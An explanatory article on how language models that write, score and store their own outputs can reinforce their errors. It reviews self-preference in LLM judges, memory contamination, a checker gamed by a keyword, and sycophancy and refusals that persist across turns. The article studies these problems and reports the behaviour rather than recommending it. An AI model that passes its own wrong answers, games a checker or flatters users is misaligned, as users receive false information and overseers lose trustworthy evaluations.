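# Self-reinforcing bias when one language model generates, scores and stores its own outputs

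## What happens when one model writes, scores and stores its own work?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce new text in reply to a prompt. The first chatbots did not keep their answers for later use. In many later systems, the model writes an answer, a model (often the same one) scores it, and a program saves the answer with its score. Days or weeks later, the model reads the saved answer as material for a new one. Developers have good reasons to build systems this way. Human scoring is slow and expensive. Memory is also useful for agents, which are models that act over many steps through tools such as a browser or a database. Without it, an agent has to rediscover the same facts every day.

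If a mistaken idea leads a model to a wrong answer, the same idea may also influence how the model scores that answer. The wrong answer can then get a high score, be stored, and later be retrieved as if it were an established fact. A self-reinforcing loop is a cycle in which an output makes similar outputs more likely later, whether or not it was correct. Correct answers can reinforce themselves too, which is the point of giving an agent a memory, so the loop does harm only to the extent that wrong answers enter it.

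### One answer, once round the loop

The loop has four roles. The generator writes the output. The scorer gives it a mark, which is a self-score if the scorer and generator are the same model. The memory writer decides what to keep and in what form. The reader uses the kept items on the next task. One model can fill all four roles, with a different prompt for each, while the customer sees a single assistant.

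In an invented example, an online shop uses a language model as its support agent. The shop sends free replacements for damaged goods if the customer reports the damage within 7 days. On Monday a customer with a cracked lamp asks how long they have to report it, and the agent answers 30 days. A second prompt asks the same model to rate the answer from 0 to 1. The reply is fluent and polite, and 30 days is a common return period, so the model gives it 0.9. The agent saves the question, answer and score. A week later another customer asks about a cracked vase. The agent searches its saved records, finds the lamp exchange and pastes it into the prompt above the new question. The prompt now contains a nearly identical question with a highly rated answer, and the model tells the second customer 30 days as well. That reply also gets 0.9 and is saved, so the search for a third customer's question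 will find two records with the same wrong answer.

No one looked up the policy. The correct answer was 7 days, so the record's true value was 0 and its score inflation, the amount by which a stored score exceeds the true value, was 0.9. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) defines this as $b = r - U$, where $r$ is the self-score and $U$ the true value. Researchers can compute $U$ afterwards on a benchmark, but the deployed agent usually has no access to it, which is why it grades itself.

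Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, describes the same cycle with two equations. Slightly simplified, they are

$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t))$

$M_{t+1} = W(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$

The agent's action $a_t$ depends on the new input $x_t$ and on what the reading function $R$ retrieves from the memory $M_t$. The writing function $W$ then builds the next memory from the current one, the input, the action, any feedback from the environment $o_t$ and any reward-like score $r_t$. In the lamp example, $o_t$ was empty, $r_t$ came from the model itself, and no outside evidence (information the generator did not write, such as a policy database's reply) entered the cycle.

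### Where the outputs go

A store is any place that keeps outputs for later use. Four kinds matter here, and they differ most in whether they affect the model's weights, the numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed while people use the model.

| Store | What it holds | How an old output comes back | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The current conversation, with any notes or summaries | The model rereads it at each turn | No |
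| External memory | Records in files, a database or a search index, kept between sessions | A program copies some of them into the prompt | No |
| Training set | Examples chosen for further training | Training adjusts the model towards them | Yes |
| Public web | Pages that people and programs publish | A search tool fetches a page, or a developer collects it as training text | Only by the second route |

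An operator who finds the bad lamp record in an external memory can delete it. Removing a fact from a model's weights is harder because, as Du points out, nobody can easily locate a single fact in them, and methods for removing one are immature. The context window fills up, and many systems then replace the older turns with a summary. A model usually writes that summary, so it takes on the memory-writer role even within one conversation. Du gives the example of an instruction on day one never to call the production database directly, which may survive the first round of summarising but be gone by the third.

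Models also help select training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a model gathers or generates data, selects the best of it, trains on the selection and evaluates the result. One example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text. Its makers had a Llama model rate pages for educational value and then trained a filter on those ratings, so the Llama model's ratings influence which pages later models train on.

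An external memory soon holds far more than a prompt can, so the program has to select which records to retrieve. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) divides the selection methods into two classes. Semantic retrieval turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and fetches the records nearest to the new question. Weighted retrieval adds other signals. The best-known scheme, from Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town, combined similarity of meaning with how recent and how important each record was, and the model itself rated the importance. In a scheme like this, the model's own score directly affects which records are retrieved. Even when retrieval uses only similarity, the score can still matter if the program shows it next to the record, because the model may rely more on a record marked 0.9.

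### Language models as judges

The scorer in these systems is commonly a second call to a language model, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) defines it as using one language model to evaluate another's outputs, typically against criteria or a rubric covering things like correctness and relevance. The practice took hold in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues used two tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, to show that capable models could grade at scale. They also reported systematic biases. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) lists these as favouring answers for their position on the page, their length, and their resemblance to the judge's own output. The last is close to what researchers now call self-preference.

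*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) gives a rough count of how often coding agents depend on a model judge. It sorts fifty published "loops", reusable specifications that let a coding agent run, check its work and try again, by the kind of check they relied on most. Half used a deterministic test, such as whether a program runs or fails. Eleven used a model judge, and most of those kept the judge separate from the model that did the work. Only 32% had developed persistent memory. This is one public catalogue read by one person, but it suggests that writing a self-score into lasting memory is the exception in programming, where tests are easy to run. Support replies and advice have no test suite, so a model judge is often the only check available.

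### Noise and shared bias

Suppose a judge is wrong a third of the time. Whether that is a nuisance or a serious problem depends on which third.

Random scoring errors don't depend on what the answer contains. The same answer might score 0.4 on one pass and 0.8 on the next, so the average of ten passes is more accurate than a single score. Averaging doesn't remove a bias, because the same answer gets the same wrong score every time. Stable scores are therefore poor evidence of accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that high agreement between a judge's first and second verdicts often occurred alongside severe position bias.

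The bias that matters most in this loop is one the writer and judge share. The lamp answer was written and approved on the same assumption, that return periods run to 30 days. Scoring it a hundred more times with the same model would produce the same approval. Researchers call these correlated errors. The writer and judge tend to fail on the same items, so their agreement proves little. A lenient judge would also pass many wrong answers, so a study has to separate leniency from shared error. *Verification Mirage* (2026) did this with questions about medical images. It looked only at answers known to be wrong, adjusted for each verifier's general leniency, and found that all six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's. Adding judges also helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies,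 cites a result that nine leading judge models provide about as much information as two independent votes.

The survey's clearest contrast between random and systematic marking errors comes from reinforcement learning, where a checker marks a model's attempts at problems and training makes the approved kind more likely. One team flipped the marks on 40% of the questions at random, and their model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean marks. Another team gave the checker a systematic flaw, so that the keyword "python" could win approval for a wrong answer. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Random errors can also ruin training, as when a different model collapsed with 30% of marks flipped. The "python" model had to discover the flaw through practice, but a generator that shares its judge's blind spot does not,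 because its ordinary mistakes are already the ones the judge passes.

### A hundred answers

In an invented example, a model writes 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. When it scores them itself, it passes 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. On average, it stores 66.5 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so about 21% of the stored answers are wrong. If a different checker also passes 95% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones, 6 wrong answers are stored, and the share of stored answers that are wrong falls to about 8%.

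The self-scorer did improve on saving everything, which would have left 30% of the saved answers wrong. Its verdict matches the truth on 78.5 answers out of 100, mostly because it approves nearly everything in a batch that is mostly right. That raw agreement would look respectable in a report, but Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is 0.41, some 38 points lower. *Reliability without Validity* found similar gaps in real judges, with a difference of 33 to 41 points between raw and chance-corrected agreement for every model it tested.

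In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define a general measure called "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The invented self-scorer has a gain of about 9 points (79 − 70), and the better checker has a gain of about 22. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, they found the smallest gains when a model checked its own solutions.

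How much a second judge helps depends on whether the first judge's errors are random noise or a bias that both judges share. Suppose a second judge with the same pass rates re-examines the 84.5 stored answers. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it passes 60% of the 18 wrong answers, leaving 10.8, and the wrong share falls to about 15%. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first judge, it passes all 18 and removes none.

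Measured pass rates vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. In the example, those rates would leave about 15% of the store wrong. They also report a scoring model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones, which would keep the store mostly correct but small. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured errors in stored lessons directly by having people inspect what agents saved after retail customer-service tasks. When an agent drew lessons from its own single attempt and stored them unchecked, 22% of the lessons presented an error the agent had made as correct. The figure was 5% when several models attempted the task, another model extracted the lessons, and the models that had made the attempts had to approve each lesson unanimously.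 At least one attempt had failed on every task, so 22% is probably high for everyday work. The second pipeline also changed several things at once, so the lower figure can't be attributed to any one of them.

### When wrong records multiply

The bias grows only if the system reuses stored items and those items change the model's output enough that new records are wrong more often than the ones already in the store. Suppose 21% of the store is wrong. If nobody reads it, the stored errors don't affect new records. If the model reads it but answers as it would have anyway, each new batch is also 21% wrong and the share doesn't change.

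In the invented example, if reading the memory lowers the generator's right answers from 70 to 65, the self-scorer admits a batch that is 25% wrong, and the store gets worse. If the memory's many good records instead raise the number to 75, the same self-scorer admits a batch that is 17% wrong, and the store slowly improves.

Stored items change what models write. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output closely resembled the retrieved output, errors included. They then varied what three agents could save. A driving agent succeeded on 40.5% of cases with a fixed memory of correct examples. Its success rate fell to 32.5% when it saved everything it did and to 37.0% when a language model chose what to save, but rose to 50.9% when the ground truth was used to choose. But for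 an agent that queried health records, the language model's filter nearly doubled accuracy over the fixed memory, from 16.9% to 31.4%, so a flawed scorer can still help if it lets through enough good material.

The loop can also run without a scorer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, started a store with ten records about a made-up company, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight random records and answered a question, and its answer was added to the store. Of 15 runs across five models, eight ended with less than a third of the store false. The other seven ended with more than half false, and in most of those nearly the whole store was false. A model's tendency toward either outcome depended on how readily it repeated what it read. On real facts, when every retrieved record was false, models repeated the falsehood about 71% of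 the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. In stores that began mostly true, retrieving records by similarity instead of at random cut the rate of takeover by false records by 50 percentage points.

Some wrong records last because they keep the agent from running the test that would expose them. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a certain software interface always fails with a certain setting. It saves the conclusion and avoids the setting from then on, so it never sees the call succeed.

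## Does a model rate its own work too highly?

A model that scores its own work can pass a wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, in which case it would make the same mistake about another model's answer. It can also do so because of self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others. Many of the judges that researchers have tested, including recent ones, show some self-preference. Its size varies a great deal with the model, the task and the method of measurement, and much of what early studies counted as self-preference turned out to be difficulty in judging hard questions.

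### Measuring self-preference

The most common test is a pairwise choice, in which the judge reads a question and two unlabelled answers, one its own and one by another model or a person, and picks the better one. The order of the answers affects the judge's choice, so researchers run each comparison twice with the answers swapped. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 reversed its choice between two news summaries in 25% of cases when the summaries swapped places. GPT-3.5 did so in 58% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

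To measure bias, researchers need a reference for how often a judge's own output should win, as well as a count of how often the judge picks it. The count alone isn't enough, because a strong model should beat a weak one most of the time.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compares models' judgments with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' replies. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 as judge agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The bias is the difference between the two rates, 0.52, and a judge that agreed with people equally often in both cases would score 0. GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight models tested. Three models had negative values, meaning they underrated their own replies.

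Human votes are expensive, so some researchers replace them with votes from "gold" judges, which are models that wrote neither answer. The DBG score in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) is a judge's preference for its own answer minus the gold judges' preference for that answer. If a judge picks its own answer 80 times in 100 and the gold judges pick it 65 times, the score is 0.15. Any error in the gold judges' preference causes an error of the same size in the score.

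*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The quality of the answer can't explain the gap, since every judge ranked the same text. However, the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study can't rule out that a judge was right about its own answer and the other seven were wrong.

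The same judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the results differed from the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the others did but scored them 0.75 points lower, which can happen when a judge marks everything harshly. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, so that figure does not by itself show extreme bias. Opus's scores for its own answers were only 0.02 points above the panel's.

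### Does the judge recognise its own text?

Panickssery and colleagues studied whether models favour their own summaries because they recognise their own writing. They defined self-recognition as the ability to tell one's own output from text by other models or people. The term refers only to better-than-chance accuracy and does not imply self-awareness.

The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Without further training, GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training each model a little further to say which of two summaries it had written. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%. They then asked the fine-tuned models which summary was better, a question the training had not covered. The better a model recognised its own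 summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. The pattern also held when they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other.

Fine-tuning could have changed the models in some other way, so the team trained further copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length, vowel count or readability. Those copies fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference. The team also checked whether fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries, which would justify a higher opinion of them. It had not. Judges gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the old ones, where 0.5 is a tie. These results are decent evidence that recognition contributes to preference, though the researchers did not call them proof. They also had no human verdicts on which summary was better, so the experiment does not show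 how much of the self-preference was undeserved.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a similar link with newer models and checkable tasks. Their judges decided whether an output met a yes-or-no criterion, such as passing a particular software test, and a program determined the correct answer. Among outputs that failed a criterion, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Across nine judges on coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own, but 0.72 for those it failed to identify. On an instruction-following test, the two ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09.

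### Or does it favour familiar text?

Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, in which the judge doesn't need to recognise anything. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. Perplexity measures how unexpected a finished text is to a given model:

$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$

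Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t_i$ given the earlier tokens. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token one tenth. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it wrote the text by choosing likely tokens. If judges favour low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it, they will favour their own text as a side effect.

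To test this, the researchers grouped pairs of replies by the difference in their perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six models in this part of the study favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. When perplexity differences were similar, four of the six also treated their own replies much like other replies. A weakness of the test is that it left out GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexity values.

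Later results suggest that familiarity is part of the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge choosing between answers in English and Chinese, and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs with similarly low perplexity and still found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on coding problems, though it was 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on following instructions. Recognition is also distinct from perplexity. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), the model's own texts had much lower perplexity than human ones, but this had little to do with the probability it assigned to having written them.

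One way to test both explanations is to remove the model's own wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences that none of them had written. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Each model still chose in a characteristic way, and a simple classifier could identify the selector 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. This result would be expected if style and wording account for most self-preference in ordinary text.

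The prompts then included a label saying who had made each selection. Judges gave a selection about 4.9 on average when the prompt called it "your own selection" and about 4.5 when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". The true author made almost no difference. So the label alone can make a judge favour work, without any effect from style or perplexity.

Other tests of labels found weaker effects or none. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries, and on XSUM both GPT models switched to the summary falsely labelled as theirs. They found no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2. When Ansari and colleagues printed the model's name above each medical answer, average self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A name may be a weaker cue than the words "your own", since the judge has to connect the name with itself. Anthropic tested its Claude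 models for self-preference by telling them that Claude had written a transcript. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the results, the label added less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and more for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### When the preference is justified

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified preferences from harmful ones. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. The tasks were mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions of fact (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). The researchers classed a preference as justified or harmful only when exactly one of the two answers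 was right.

Most of the self-preference in strong models was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on MATH500, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. For example, a model might make 100 comparisons in which its own answer is right 96 times and wrong 4 times. If it picks its own answer in 93 of the 96 and in 3 of the 4, it votes for itself 96 times in total. About 97% of those votes are correct, but the model still prefers its own answer in 75% of the cases where that answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that on mathematics and factual questions, stronger models made fewer mistakes but preferred their own answer in a larger share of the cases where it was wrong.

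### How much is left after controlling for hard questions?

That 86% may not show favouritism. A model probably finds the questions it got wrong hard, and it may be bad at judging anybody's answers to them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and replaced that answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from a different model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as readily, its original vote was not due to authorship.

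They reran the experiments of four earlier papers in this way, including ones by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, making 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original methods measured went beyond the control. In 44% of the experiments, the judge had no self-preference left or judged its own answers more harshly than the other model's. The table gives some of their results. The third column is the average probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer, and the fourth is how far this exceeds the probability that it votes for another model's inferior answer.

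| Judge | Task | Vote for own inferior answer | Excess over the control | Inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points | 145 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MBPP+ | 25.8% | +10.3 points | 45 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

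The last row complicates the 2024 finding. On the same kind of summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to favor an inferior summary when it had written that summary itself than when another model had. The link between recognition and preference could still hold, but the preference that Panickssery and colleagues observed in the original GPT-4 no longer looks undeserved. For the largest Qwen and Llama models, however, a bias of 10 to 23 points often remains. Some of those estimates rest on very few mistakes, because strong models make few.

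The control is imperfect because two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways, and one may be easier to catch. When the researchers kept only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but less precise. For summaries and other open-ended tasks, they also had to let models decide which answer was inferior.

Their judges were mostly models from 2024, and Pombal and colleagues found a much larger bias in at least one newer model. GPT-5 judged whether programs would pass particular tests on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. It wrongly passed 38% of its own failures but only about 2% of those by unrelated models. Part of the difference arises because a strong model's bugs are subtler. But on tests that both GPT-5 and a similarly capable model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failure, depending on the other model.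 GPT-5 had the largest bias of the twelve judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall ratio of 1.78, and Qwen 3 235B had a ratio of 0.83, meaning it was slightly stricter on its own work.

Having the judge reason before its verdict gives mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced harmful self-preference on mathematics and factual questions, and that models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with their control in place, and some Qwen models became more biased. Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the instruction-following test and saw no reduction in bias.

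### Steering the judge away from itself

If self-preference corresponds to an identifiable pattern inside the model, it might be possible to suppress that pattern directly. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs, without changing the model's weights.

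Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B as it compared its own XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models, acting as gold judges, decided which of Llama's votes for its own summaries were unjustified. The researchers built one version of the vector by subtracting the average activations for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased ones, and another by searching for a vector that made the desired verdict more probable.

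When the prompt hid authorship, both vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified votes. A written warning about self-preference reversed none of them, and fine-tuning the judge on examples reversed 49%. But the vectors also reversed many correct votes. The averaged vector overturned 87% of the votes in which Llama had rightly preferred its own summary, but only 23% of those in which it had rightly preferred GPT-3.5's. It seems to have pushed the judge away from its own summaries regardless of their quality. The vector found by search overturned about half of the correct votes of each kind. Fine-tuning overturned far fewer, 11% of the correct votes for Llama's summaries and 8% of those for GPT-3.5's. These results come from one small judge on one summarisation dataset, and the method requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an interface don't usually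 give.

### Which part of the bias feeds a loop?

A self-reinforcing loop requires the model to be lenient on its own wrong answers. This is narrower than self-preference, which also includes preferring its own right answer to another model's equally right one, a choice that stores no error. Most of the measures above capture this leniency only indirectly.

Many loops also have no rival answer for comparison. The lamp agent gave a single reply a score of 0.9, and a program that saves everything above a threshold such as 0.7 would use only that score. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own medical answers high but gave them low scores. It would show a strong bias toward its own answers in a contest between models, but might save too few of them in a memory with a fixed threshold.

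The raw pass rates of Pombal and colleagues are the most relevant to a loop, because the judge sees one output and passes or fails it on each test. They also show that a judge can be dangerous without favouring its own work. Gemma 3 12B wrongly passed 60% of the coding tests that its own outputs had failed and 61% of those that unrelated models' outputs had failed. It would store its own mistakes faster than GPT-5, which wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and had far fewer of them to begin with.

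The timing of the score may also matter. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated an action as safer and more correct when they believed they had taken it themselves than when the same action was attributed neutrally. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated, which is when a system that scores each answer before saving it produces the score.

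## How do a model's earlier outputs bias it within one session?

In the lamp example, the wrong answer was stored in a database and retrieved a week later. Within a single conversation, the model reads its wrong answer again at the next turn, because it rereads the conversation each time it replies. If the same customer then asks about a cracked vase, the prompt already contains the agent's statement that customers have 30 days.

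### Fixed weights, changing context

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but it predicts each token from a text that grows with every turn and includes its own earlier replies. These replies influence the prediction in the same way as the user's messages, apart from markers that show whose turn it was. A wrong statement in one reply can therefore make later statements that agree with it more likely. Deleting the statement and anything later built on it removes this effect.

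Developers rely on a model's dependence on its context when they put worked examples in a prompt for the model to follow, a process researchers call in-context learning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model's earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes for the same reason. The model produces a likely continuation of its context, and after a run of mistakes, another mistake is likely.

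### Does a behaviour carry over to the next turn?

In *Old Habits Die Hard* (ICML 2026), Simhi, Barez and colleagues measured how far three behaviours persist from turn to turn: hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (deferring to the user at the expense of the truth). For each model and dataset pair, they ran 100 simulated conversations of 20 turns, ordering the questions so that each resembled the one before. A program labelled the answers by matching words and phrases, and 6.5% of the 900 labels the researchers checked by hand were wrong.

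They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. There are two states, behaviour present and behaviour absent, and the measure of persistence is the sum of the probabilities of staying in each, known as the trace:

$\text{Tr}(T) = P(\text{present} \mid \text{present}) + P(\text{absent} \mid \text{absent})$

If the previous turn makes no difference, the trace is 1. Any excess over 1 is the behaviour's probability after a turn that showed it minus its probability after a turn that didn't. On the Natural Questions dataset, for example, the models answered wrongly 74% of the time after a wrong answer and 62% of the time after a right one. The trace was 1.13, which matches this 12-point difference apart from rounding. The trace averaged 1.31 over six datasets and three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B).

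This result is harder to interpret because the questions were sorted, which put similar ones together. A model that knows little about cricket will get several cricket questions in a row wrong even if it answers each in a separate session, and a run of similar harmful requests will draw a run of refusals. Two further tests help to separate this effect of sorting from a real effect of the conversation. In one, the researchers shuffled the questions. In the other, they compared Llama's answers to the same question after a turn that showed the behaviour and after one that did not. The table gives the traces, and its last column is the sum of the probabilities the researchers report.

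| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Rejecting a doubtful user's right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Accepting a confident user's wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

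Simhi and colleagues attribute the lower trace in shuffled conversations to the loss of a coherent topic, which weakens the influence of earlier turns. They may be partly right, but shuffling also breaks up runs of similar questions, which would lower the trace too. With the question held fixed, a previous wrong answer raised the chance of another by only about 3 points, while a previous sycophantic answer raised the chance of another by 13 to 20. So the carryover looks real, but the average trace of 1.31 probably overstates it, especially for factual mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the four datasets they were tested on, but those conversations used sorted questions, so these figures may overstate the carryover too.

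The researchers also looked for the carryover in the models' activations. They recorded activations at the first token of each answer, in a layer about 85% of the way through the model, and averaged them separately for answers with and without a behaviour. The angle between the two averages indicates how differently the model represents the two cases. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for wrong answers. Across the 18 pairings of model and dataset, traces tended to be larger where the angle was larger (a rank correlation of 0.78). When a model switched into or out of a behaviour, its activations rotated only 77% of the way from one state to the other on average.

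Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap". They did not alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changed, so they have described a pattern but not yet shown that it causes the behaviour. In the shuffled conversations, most of the carryover vanished even though the angles stayed about the same, so a wide angle is evidently not enough to keep a model behaving as it did before.

### What planted mistakes do

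Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether mistakes cause further mistakes by planting some in models' histories. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then tested it at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically make the new answer count as wrong.

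Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their context were correct. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted mistakes rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were no more resistant to it than smaller ones. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced the effect in a model that did not reason first. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results.

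Adding numbers is an artificial task, but the researchers also read records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that it is often a matter of opinion which step in a run was wrong.

Reasoning gives less protection when the model has to read the faulty text to do its task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On ten problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a single wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5% and Qwen3-32B's from 65.0% to 41.3%. GPT-5's fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%. On any of four sets of competition problems, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini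 3 Pro at most about 4.

Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. Results from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, help explain why. A program can compare the structure of different attempts at the puzzle, and the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts they made without seeing it. A model can apparently reject an answer and still reuse the reasoning behind it. The wrong solutions came from a few of the better open models, so most models were reading another model's mistakes, and text in the context can therefore have this effect whether or not the model wrote it.

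*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. This "blind spot" rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The average for fourteen open models was 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the rate by 89.3%, so the models could often find the error but did not check for it unprompted.

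### Generate, critique, rewrite

In the experiments described so far, a model only read its earlier work. Many systems also have the model judge that work and improve it, a method called self-refinement. The model writes a draft, lists the draft's faults and scores it in response to a second prompt, then uses that critique to rewrite the draft in response to a third. The cycle then repeats with the new version. The same model writes and scores each draft, and its critique becomes part of the context for the next one.

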